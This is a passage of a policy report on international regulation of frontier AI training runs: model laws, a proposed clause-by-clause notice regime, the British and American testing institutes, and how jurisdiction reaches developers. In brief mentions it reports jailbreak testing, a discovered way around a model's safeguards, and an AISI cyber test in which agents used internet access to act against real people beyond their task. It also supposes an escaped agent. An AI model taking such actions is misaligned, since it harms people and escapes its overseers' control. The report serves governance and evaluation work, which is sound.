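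The shared principles are weak evidence of borrowing, because the OECD's 2019 recommendations on AI also include transparency, explainability and safety. Kazakhstan's law also bans uses such as social scoring and sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's does. The part of Kazakhstan's law closest to the subject of training defines "data libraries", which are collections of data suitable for training AI models, and the people who assemble them. The law appears to have no compute threshold and no duty to report a training run. Kazakhstan seems to have written its law alongside the CIS model, with some exchange of ideas, rather than enacting the model.

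Other members have done less with the text. The Assembly's report lists it among eight model texts that Kyrgyzstan took into account in its Digital Code. Its entries for Armenia, Belarus, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan mention other model laws but not this one. Russian legislators say they consider the text when revising digital legislation and used it to prepare papers for a parliamentary hearing. Belarusian scientists drafted the text, but BelTA's *Belarus to draft AI development concept* (2025) reports that passing a law there could take several years, according to an August 2025 statement by Sergei Kruglikov, who heads the institute. He said Belarus would first write a "concept" for developing AI.

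This evidence may overstate how well model laws work, because the Assembly compiled its report from parliaments' own accounts, and both the Assembly and the parliaments have an interest in showing success. The report credits Russia with the leading role in drafting model laws and describes how committees of the State Duma, the lower house, try to bring them as close as possible to existing Russian law. In many fields, model laws therefore help spread Russian rules to other countries. Russia had no general AI statute to export in April 2025, which may help explain why the AI text consists mostly of principles.

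The procedure for receiving model laws is more useful than the 2025 CIS text itself. Kyrgyzstan's parliamentary rules require the relevant committees to consider every model law from an interparliamentary body. Tajikistan plans to let its lower house debate and vote on them. A state can still reject a model law, but its legislators have to consider it first. UNCITRAL has no comparable way to put its work before a parliament.

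Russia has since passed its own law on large AI models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that it covers "large fundamental" models with at least 1 billion parameters. That is a low bar. If a developer trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives:

6 × 10^9 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. The law mainly serves industrial policy. It creates "sovereign" and "national" categories for models whose developers process the data in Russia, and the government may require officials to use only these models in sensitive systems. Interfax also describes support for developers, including access to training data, but mentions no duty to report a training run.

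### Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino) brings together members of the region's national legislatures and drafts model laws for them. Its draft model law on AI mainly covers ethics, rights and uses. Judging by published descriptions, it contains nothing on large training runs.

In its 2024 continental strategy, the African Union asks governments to invest in skills, data and computing, and to write AI laws suited to African conditions. The strategy contains nothing on large training runs. The Pan-African Parliament, the Union's advisory assembly, has also discussed AI but has not proposed that developers report training runs.

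The Association of Southeast Asian Nations goes a little further in its voluntary guidance for companies. Its first guide, published in 2024, covers ethics and risk management. A 2025 supplement on generative AI recommends incident reporting and outside testing. Neither document sets a compute threshold or suggests that developers notify a government before training.

Few countries in these regions have a company that trains frontier models, so the omission is understandable. But it leaves a government that wants a rule on training runs without a neutral text to start from. The government can copy the law of California, South Korea or the EU, including the provisions those legislatures wrote for their own circumstances.

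### A model law on training runs, clause by clause

Existing laws contain most of the parts a model law would need. Nine clauses would cover the subject. For each clause, the important choice is whether every state must enact the same wording. Uniform wording matters most where differences would force a developer to calculate, file or explain the same thing twice.

| Clause | Possible rule | Identical or local |
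|---|---|---|
| Covered developer | Whoever directs the run and controls the resulting weights; a company that modifies a model only if it adds more than a third of the original compute | Identical, except for the link that brings a foreign company under the law |
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP, set in a schedule with one counting method and reviewed every year | Identical |
| Moment of notice | Before pre-training starts; again if planned compute rises by a quarter, and when training ends | Identical |
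| Contents | One standard form | Identical |
| Receiving authority | One named office in each state | Local |
| Confidentiality | No release to the public; officials share notices only with authorities under the same rule | Identical minimum |
| Evaluation | Before release, a summary of tests for an agreed list of dangers | Identical format; local choice of who tests and whether officials can delay release |
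| Foreign filings | A notice filed in one enacting state counts in the others | Identical |
| Penalties | A penalty for missing, late or false notices | Local amounts and procedure |

The definition of "developer" has to identify one company for each training run. A start-up may design a model, rent chips from a cloud company and share the weights with an investor. If the law covered all three, each might wait for another to file. Control over the weights is a practical test, because the company that controls them decides what happens to the model next. The one-third limit comes from the EU and would exempt a customer like the one in the South Korean example.

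A shared method of counting compute matters more than a shared threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer uses 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data. The total is 1.01 × 10^26 if a state counts both, but a state that ignores synthetic data would put the same model below the threshold. The developer would need two sets of calculations and could owe a notice in only one state. Different thresholds cause less trouble if the counting method is the same. The EU, for example, could keep its threshold of 10^25 and accept the standard form for every model above it.

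The schedule lets governments change the compute figure without reopening the statute. Enacting states could adopt a new figure the way shipping law adopts most technical amendments. Under the 1974 safety convention, these take effect on a fixed date unless enough states object. Amendments to an earlier convention needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of its members, and several never took effect because too few governments responded. Where a constitution doesn't allow a figure chosen abroad to become law automatically, a minister would need to adopt it by order, preferably before a deadline.

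Developers should give notice no later than the start of pre-training. Under the EU's two-week allowance, a developer that decides late on a run could file after training has begun. An earlier deadline would add little burden, because developers plan such runs weeks ahead. The second notice covers changes to the plan. For example, a developer that announced 2 × 10^26 FLOP would file again if it extended the run to 2.5 × 10^26.

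The standard form could start from the first notice that Erben and colleagues recommend, which covers the chips, schedule and architecture. It would add the developer's contact details, the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it, and the country where training takes place. That is more than the EU's short notice includes and far less than the revoked American order required. The exact address of the data centre should stay off the form, because it would help anyone planning to steal the weights. A state that wants to ask about jobs or electricity can do so separately, without delaying the notice.

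The model text could leave a blank for each state to name the receiving authority, as in UNCITRAL's model laws. Illinois could name its emergency agency and South Korea its science ministry. Developers would lose nothing as long as they had only one office to deal with in each state.

All states need to meet a common minimum standard of confidentiality. If nineteen states kept notices secret and a twentieth had to release them on request, a rival could get them from the twentieth. The drafters should put the exemption from disclosure in the same clause as the documents it protects, because a cross-reference between the two can easily go wrong when the text is copied, as New York's did. Authorities could still publish yearly totals, such as the number of notices and the range of compute, to give the public some idea of the pace of development.

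The evaluation clause concerns the finished model, so it should be separate from the duty to notify. A state with little testing capacity could then enact the duty to notify first. The four dangers in the EU's code would be a reasonable starting list for evaluations. A shared format for results would let officials compare them, but a shared pass mark would be premature while testing methods are so inconsistent and states differ so much on whether officials should be able to hold back a model.

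The text could leave the publication of safety frameworks to local law, since anyone can already read the ones that developers post under California's.

Penalties depend on institutions that a model law can't change, so the common text only needs to require some penalty and make sure it covers false statements. It should also prevent ten states from each fining a developer for the same missing notice, for example by letting only the state responsible for the filing punish it.

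### Recognition of foreign filings

Unless states recognized each other's filings, a developer would have to file the same paperwork in every enacting state, even if the laws were identical. A developer that sells in ten of these states and owes each one three notices per training run would send thirty notices for each run. Developers already face this problem with incident reports in California, New York and Illinois.

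UNCITRAL has a model for this as well. Under its 1997 law on cross-border insolvency, a court must recognise a foreign bankruptcy case that passes a short list of formal tests. It doesn't re-examine whether the company was really insolvent, and it can refuse only if recognition would be "manifestly contrary to the public policy" of its own state. Training notices could work in much the same way:

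1. The developer files in the enacting state where it has its head office. If that state has not enacted the law, the developer chooses an enacting state where it sells and keeps to that choice for several years.
2. The authority there checks that the form is complete and issues a reference number.
3. The developer sends the number, its name and the approximate compute to the other enacting states where it operates. This satisfies its duty to notify them.
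4. Those authorities can obtain the full form from the first authority and put questions to the developer.
5. They can reject the filing only for reasons that the law lists, such as false information or a change in the first state's law that removes a core clause.

This reduces thirty full notices to three, plus some very short messages. It also limits how many offices hold sensitive details, a number that would otherwise rise as more jurisdictions adopted the law.

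Developers might choose the state whose officials ask the fewest questions. The fourth step is the main protection against this, since a British or Brazilian official could still ask questions that the first authority did not. The ban on frequent changes would also help. Neither would be enough if the first authority failed to notice that a developer had not filed, so the other states should keep the power to demand a notice directly.

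Evaluations are harder to recognise than notices, because a notice mostly states facts about chips and dates, whereas accepting a foreign evaluation means trusting the people who ran the tests. The chemical industry shows how this can work. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and standards of good practice. Each government still decides whether the chemical is safe enough to sell. This spares companies a great deal of repeated testing, but it depends on detailed methods and regular laboratory inspections, which frontier AI doesn't yet have. A first model law should therefore make recognition compulsory for notices and optional for evaluations.

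The drafters would also need to discourage states from adding their own conditions on recognition. South Africa enacted UNCITRAL's insolvency law in 2000 but applied it only to countries that the justice minister designated. For at least two decades, ministers designated none, so the law had no effect. South Korea's extra conditions for Article 32 show that AI law has the same weakness. The drafters could list core clauses and limit recognition to states that have enacted all of them unchanged, which would give governments a reason not to alter the text.

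### Two objections

Critics could object that few states host training runs of this size, so that most adopters would be legislating for events that never happen. This is largely true today. Kazakhstan opened a state supercomputer in 2025 that officials rate at about 2 × 10^18 operations per second. If a training run achieved 40 per cent of that speed:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 2 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

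That is almost four years, and the official rating probably overstates the machine's speed because it is for low-precision arithmetic. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take less than five months on the same machine.

The usual reply is that a state can be a market or a future host even if it trains nothing now. Developers are building very large data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere, and a government can more easily impose a reporting duty before it has a data centre to lose. Wide adoption would also leave fewer places where a developer could avoid giving notice. This reply does not apply to a small country with neither a large market nor plans for such a data centre. That country would do better to follow Vietnam and regulate the uses of AI.

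A stronger form of the objection is that the runs take place mostly in the United States and China, which have no national duty to report them. A model law can't create the political will they lack. But American states could adopt one individually, and they have already copied a frontier law within months. The most likely early users are those states and medium-sized hosts of training runs, such as the Gulf countries.

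The other objection is that a fixed text becomes outdated too quickly. The CIS took 23 months to write its model law, and UNCITRAL needed about three years for the arbitration text. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year. Even at the lower rate, it would grow about fourteenfold in 23 months, so a compute threshold chosen at the first meeting would be badly out of date by the final vote. Revision is also slow. UNCITRAL amended its arbitration law in 2006, but many states still have the 1985 version.

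The schedule takes care of most of this, because officials could raise the figure or change the form without a new vote in every parliament. It would not help if training compute stopped being a useful measure, for example because developers obtained most new capabilities from computation after release. An expiry date would then force legislators to reconsider, but if every state had its own date, the laws would soon differ. A safer statute would contain only the provisions that change slowly, such as the duty to notify, confidentiality and recognition, and let the schedule define both the measure and the figure. Governments could then replace FLOP with a better measure while keeping their existing offices and filing procedures.

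## Government testing institutes and shared evaluations

One state can rely on another's evaluation of a model only if the two test models in much the same way. American and European legislators have left the methods largely open. Government institutes do much of the test design, and their staff share software, questions and results with colleagues abroad without waiting for a law.

The political scientist Peter Haas studied how a policy like this can spread through an "epistemic community", a group of specialists who agree on what a problem is and what counts as evidence about it. In his best-known case, Mediterranean governments that were often hostile to one another agreed in the 1970s to reduce pollution of the sea. Haas found that the governments that gave marine scientists and ecologists a say in policy went furthest in carrying out the agreement. AI testers could gain similar influence,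 because a legislature that wants to require evaluations needs a method that works, and its advisers will probably recommend the one they already use.

This is a limited form of what diffusion researchers call learning. Testers can see whether a test separates capable models from weak ones, but they know much less about whether testing makes released models safer.

One method of running evaluations has already spread between countries through Inspect, a free program written by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. Inspect gives testers a common way to set a task, give the model tools, record what it does and score the result, so an institute that uses it can rerun a British test without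 rebuilding it.

### The British and American institutes

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, but has no legal power to make developers hand them over. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), put the institute's technical staff at more than a hundred.

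AISI's December 2026 results show how quickly its tests can become outdated. It had spent five months building "Zero Energy", which simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does secret commercial research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the attack on this network, and that AISI said the test "was solved the first time we used it". TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* adds that AISI had planned to use the test for several months, and that GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50.

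The American body also dates from 2023 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

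NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre therefore has reason to help other institutes improve their tests, but also to object if their governments make those tests compulsory for American companies.

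The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. NIST has announced key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, but another institute can't learn from them how a particular model performed.

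Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from The Information of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could soften unwelcome findings. Others think closer contact with the president might bring the centre more money and influence. The critics' concern matters more to a foreign government deciding whether to trust an American evaluation, because that government would need to know that the testers had reached their own conclusions.

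### Three joint tests

The two institutes were among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other eight represented Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

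American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first joint exercise, which it ran for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on its ability in several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering questions about a given text. Meta publishes the model's weights, so every team could obtain the same ones. The exercise was a pilot to find problems with the methods before the members attempted anything larger.

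For the second exercise, in February 2025, teams tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, along with "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Both another language model and human reviewers graded the answers.

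The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated grader's reliability also varied, so a gap between, say, the Korean and French scores could come from the model, the translation or the grading. In its report, the network recommended translations that suit the local culture, better-tested instructions for automated graders and clearer guidance for human graders.

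The third exercise, later in 2025, covered agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The teams took their tasks from public benchmarks and focused on how to test agents rather than on the scores. According to the published report, nine members took part, and the United States was not among them.

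These exercises produced advice and reusable material, but did not set a common pass mark or any test that members must run. Formal standards may come later. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

### What two institutes must fix to get comparable results

Two competent teams can test the same model and report very different scores. To prevent this, they need to agree on at least six things.

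| What to agree on | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | Developers adjust models until release, and a compressed copy of an open model may perform worse than the original |
| Safeguards | A filter may block a task that the model could do |
| Tools and instructions | An agent with a web browser and a code editor can solve more tasks than one that can only write text |
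| Attempts, time and tokens | More tries and longer reasoning raise the success rate |
| Tasks and translations | A clumsy translation can make a harmful request look harmless |
| Scoring | Graders may disagree about what counts as harmful or successful |

The number of attempts can matter more than any difference between models. If a model has a probability p of solving a task in one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k tries is:

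1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. An institute that gives the model one try could truthfully report that it usually fails, while an institute that gives it ten could report that it almost always succeeds.

Chance also separates results. Suppose two institutes each draw 100 tasks at random from a large bank, and the model's true success rate is 60 per cent. The standard error of each score is:

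√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times that of each score, or about 7 percentage points. The institutes' scores could therefore differ by 13 points without either institute having made a mistake. With 1,000 tasks each, this range falls to about 4 points. Using identical tasks also removes most of this variation.

Scoring an AI agent is harder than marking a model's answer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is right may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Two institutes sharing an evaluation would need to agree on which steps to examine and which count as failures.

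The Zero Energy results depend on several of these choices. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models lacked the usual safeguards against helping with attacks. OpenAI says that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and that the public version has stricter protections. An institute that tested the public version might well record a refusal where AISI recorded a successful attack, and both results would be correct. AISI measured what the model can do, which matters if someone steals the weights or defeats the safeguards, and the other institute would have measured what an ordinary customer can get from it.

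The need to keep test tasks secret makes agreement harder. If testers publish their tasks, developers may train on them, as they can with China's question banks, and some tasks would also help an attacker. Institutes can share such tasks privately, but only with partners they trust to keep them secure, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

### Voluntary access in the United States

The American centre signed its first testing agreements in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

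The White House briefly considered going further after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, as saying that officials were studying an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe".

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 was much milder. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14. If the developer agrees, the signed order allows the government up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which use their early access to strengthen their own defences.

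Under the order, officials must develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, which was to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property.

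The trigger is therefore a model's measured cyber capability, whereas the revoked 2023 order used training compute. A foreign legislature would struggle to copy this trigger because the tests behind it are classified.

On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani account based on Financial Times reporting, says officials acted after discovering a way around the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The temporary restrictions showed that Washington could cut off foreign testers along with other foreign users.

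### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September 2026. AISI did not receive it, the first time it had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. After the Financial Times broke the story, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not received the model. He wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

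Anthropic's reason is less certain. Some British officials suspected a request from Washington, but Minval Politika describes this as unconfirmed. The company said only that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. It cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that account only if American testers had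 already finished or had allowed an exception.

Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the Telegraph reported a reversal on 11 October. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so his announcement doesn't establish that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to models before release.

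Public evidence does not establish Infosecurity Magazine's claim that the Trump administration had blocked every testing body outside the United States. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and AISI had lacked Mythos 5.1 since the start of September.

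AISI also interrupted some of its testing for an unrelated reason, without White House involvement. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that it could resume most evaluations.

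When asked how long the renewed access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". OpenAI said that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so at least one of the two companies Politico named was cooperating again by the autumn.

### Britain's missing frontier AI law

Britain has one of the world's most experienced testing institutes but no frontier AI statute. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government mentioned legislation that July but has not published a bill. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was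 still struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

Narayan has promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but hasn't committed to a frontier AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham didn't mention one in his announcement of 30 November, although he warned that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said the budget had provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protecting public services. British law still doesn't require developers to give notice of a training run, submit a model for testing or publish a safety framework.

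The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may create a narrower duty. It would require essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan plans amendments on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents and near misses. Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that the amendments' value would depend on who must report and how the law defines an incident. He also doubted that reporting would help much without better monitoring, since outsiders have often learned of break-ins by agents months later.

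In his October speech, Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison also supports the case for a statute, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills. Britain has built up AISI's expertise without giving it an equivalent right, so it can test a model only if the developer agrees.

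In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, the Oxford researchers Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that a British statute could influence developers and legislators elsewhere through a "London Effect", a British version of the Brussels Effect. They also wanted the bill to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, while letting Britain keep the power to act in an emergency against companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country.

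Britain already treats medicines in a similar way. Since January 2024, its medicines regulator has been able to rely on approvals from trusted regulators elsewhere, such as those in the United States, the EU and Japan, though it can still refuse a product. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that no single state can create an equivalent system for AI.

The London Effect would have less market power behind it than the Brussels Effect, because a developer loses fewer customers by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. Britain's main advantage is its testers, whose findings developers can use to fix their models. That gives companies a reason to cooperate even without a law, as most have done.

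The events of 2026 could strengthen or weaken the case for a statute, depending on why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic acted alone, a law that made testing a condition of sale in Britain would have given ministers leverage. If it acted at Washington's request, a British law would not have removed the American pressure. And if an American export order had forbidden the transfer, Anthropic could have obeyed both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain.

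### Does any law accept another state's evaluation?

None of the frontier AI laws in the United States, the EU, South Korea or China appears to let a developer replace a required evaluation with one conducted by another country's government. Illinois accepts compliance with equivalent US federal rules, but this does not involve another country's government.

The nearest provision is Article 39 of the EU's AI Act. If the EU has an agreement with another country, testing bodies there can be authorised to check high-risk AI products for the European market. They would apply European rules, and the article doesn't cover evaluations of general-purpose models. A developer could presumably include AISI's findings in its report to the EU's AI Office, but the Office would still form its own view of the risk.

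Computer security offers a closer precedent for what the institutes might do. In the 1990s, experts from North American and European governments merged their separate rules for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards into the Common Criteria. Several governments then agreed to accept certificates issued under it by one another's approved bodies, and more than 30 countries now take part. Since 2014, however, members have generally had to recognise only the less demanding levels of testing. Governments still prefer to check the most sensitive products themselves or rely on a smaller group of close partners.

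AI evaluations could follow the same order. States could first accept each other's results on published tasks and openly available models, such as the network's tests in ten languages, because anyone who doubted a result could repeat the test. They would accept tests for cyberattacks and weapons last, because those depend on secret tasks, unreleased models and a developer's willingness to switch off its safeguards. A foreign government would have to take much of the result on trust.

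## Developers that train in one country and sell in another

A frontier developer can have its head office in one country, train its model in a second and earn most of its revenue in a third. A legislature that wants to require notice of the training run, or a test of the finished model, has to choose which fact brings the developer under its law. Lawyers call such a fact a connection. The choice determines whether a developer can avoid the law by moving, and whether any official learns of a model that its developer never sells.

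### What can move

A company can often move its legal registration with a vote and some paperwork. Tesla's shareholders voted in 2024 to move its registration from Delaware to Texas, and the company did not have to move any factories. Leaving a country costs more than leaving a state, because many governments tax a departing company on its unrealised gains.

A data centre takes years to build and may need as much electricity as a city, so developers rarely abandon one. A training run is easier to move, because the developer can rent chips already running elsewhere. Staff are harder to move than a training run. Most experienced researchers live around San Francisco, London, Beijing and a few other cities, and many would rather join a nearby rival than emigrate with their employer.

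The finished model moves most easily of all. At two bytes for each parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up:

2 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^12 bytes

That is 4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Customers who use the model over the internet don't even need a copy, so a developer can sell in a country where it has no office, chips or employees.

### Four connections and what each one misses

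| Connection | Where it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training | New York's law, as one of several alternatives | Models trained elsewhere and sold to local customers |
| Seat | The American reporting rule proposed in 2024, which would have followed US companies abroad | Foreign developers, and companies that move their registration |
| Sale | The EU's AI Act | Models that the developer never sells, or sells only elsewhere |
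| Number of users | South Korea's test for appointing a local representative | Powerful models with few users, and every model before its release |

As amended in 2026, *Article 2 Scope* applies the EU's AI Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is "established or located within the Union or in a third country". If a model reaches the EU inside another company's product, the original developer keeps its duties for the model unless it has expressly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If it has, the company that brings the model into the EU becomes the provider. That company may learn of the model only after training has finished, in which case the Commission gets no advance notice of the training run.

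Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains that Article 4(1) of the Act covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. The forum thinks this could include an indirect effect from a system that nobody sells in South Korea, which would make the Act's reach wider than the EU's. A rule this broad closes some gaps in coverage, but it also makes it hard for a foreign company to know when it has to comply.

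California's statute barely addresses what connection a developer must have to the state. Its definition of a frontier developer, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold, without specifying where. New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState suggests that this limit could protect the act from a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade.

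The US Supreme Court has interpreted the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to regulate interstate commerce, fairly generously to states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. A state can therefore regulate how producers elsewhere make products sold within its borders. This helps California regulate AI developers that sell there, but it would help much less with a developer that has no business in the state, and a court might refuse to hear a case against one.

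### One training run under three laws

Suppose a company headquartered in state A plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a rented data centre in state B. Neither state has a frontier AI law. The company had revenue of $3 billion last year. It sells older models in the EU, California and South Korea, and intends to sell the new one there too. The dates below are hypothetical too.

| Date | Event | EU | California | South Korea |
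|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company settles on the run | Notice due by 15 March | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 April | Training starts in state B | Nothing further to file | The company's published safety framework must cover the model | Nothing |
| 1 September | Staff begin using the model | Nothing further to file | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Nothing |
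| 1 December | The company releases the model | Evaluation and a representative in the EU by this date; incident reports afterwards | Report on the model by this date | If all three conditions are met, safety results and incident reports |

The Korean duties start last because they depend on the developer providing the system to somebody. According to Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act defines a developer as an entity that "develops and provides AI". The company must submit its safety documents within three months of determining whether its system meets the conditions. If it made that determination on the day of release, the documents would be due in Seoul by 1 March 2028, almost a year after the notice reached Brussels.

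The company might try to delay its European notice by citing Article 2, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the duty to give advance notice with little purpose, but no court has yet ruled on it.

State A could summon the company's directors, and state B could send inspectors to the data centre. In this example neither state receives any documents, and the three governments that do receive them have no power to act in either place.

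### The same model, never released

If the company decides from the start to keep the model for its own staff, it usually doesn't have to give the European notice, because the Act regulates models on the market. However, the European Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

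A company that used the model to screen job applicants in Paris would therefore have to give notice, but it probably would not if its researchers used the model only for experiments on the next model. Many cases fall in between. For example, the model might write much of the software behind a product that Europeans buy, and lawyers could dispute whether that work was "essential". The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, so the answer is uncertain even where their wording is clear.

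In South Korea the company would probably have no obligations under Article 32, since it doesn't provide the model to anyone. New York's law would apply if the model operated partly in the state, which might include use by staff in a Manhattan office. California has the clearest rule, under which the company must send the state summaries of risks from internal use even though this model has no customers. Because the company sells older models in California, the attorney general can realistically sue it.

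If an agent based on such a model escaped and entered a European company's computers, the Commission might point out that the exclusion in Article 2 does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But that phrase fits an accident poorly, because the Act uses it for planned trials of a system in ordinary surroundings.

Only two of the four connections in the table, the developer's seat and the place of training, exist for every model, whether or not it is sold. A legislature that wants information about internal models has to use one of these two, or follow California and regulate whoever does the training. The United States and China can contribute by far the most to regulating internal models, because most frontier developers have their seats there.

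### When moving pays

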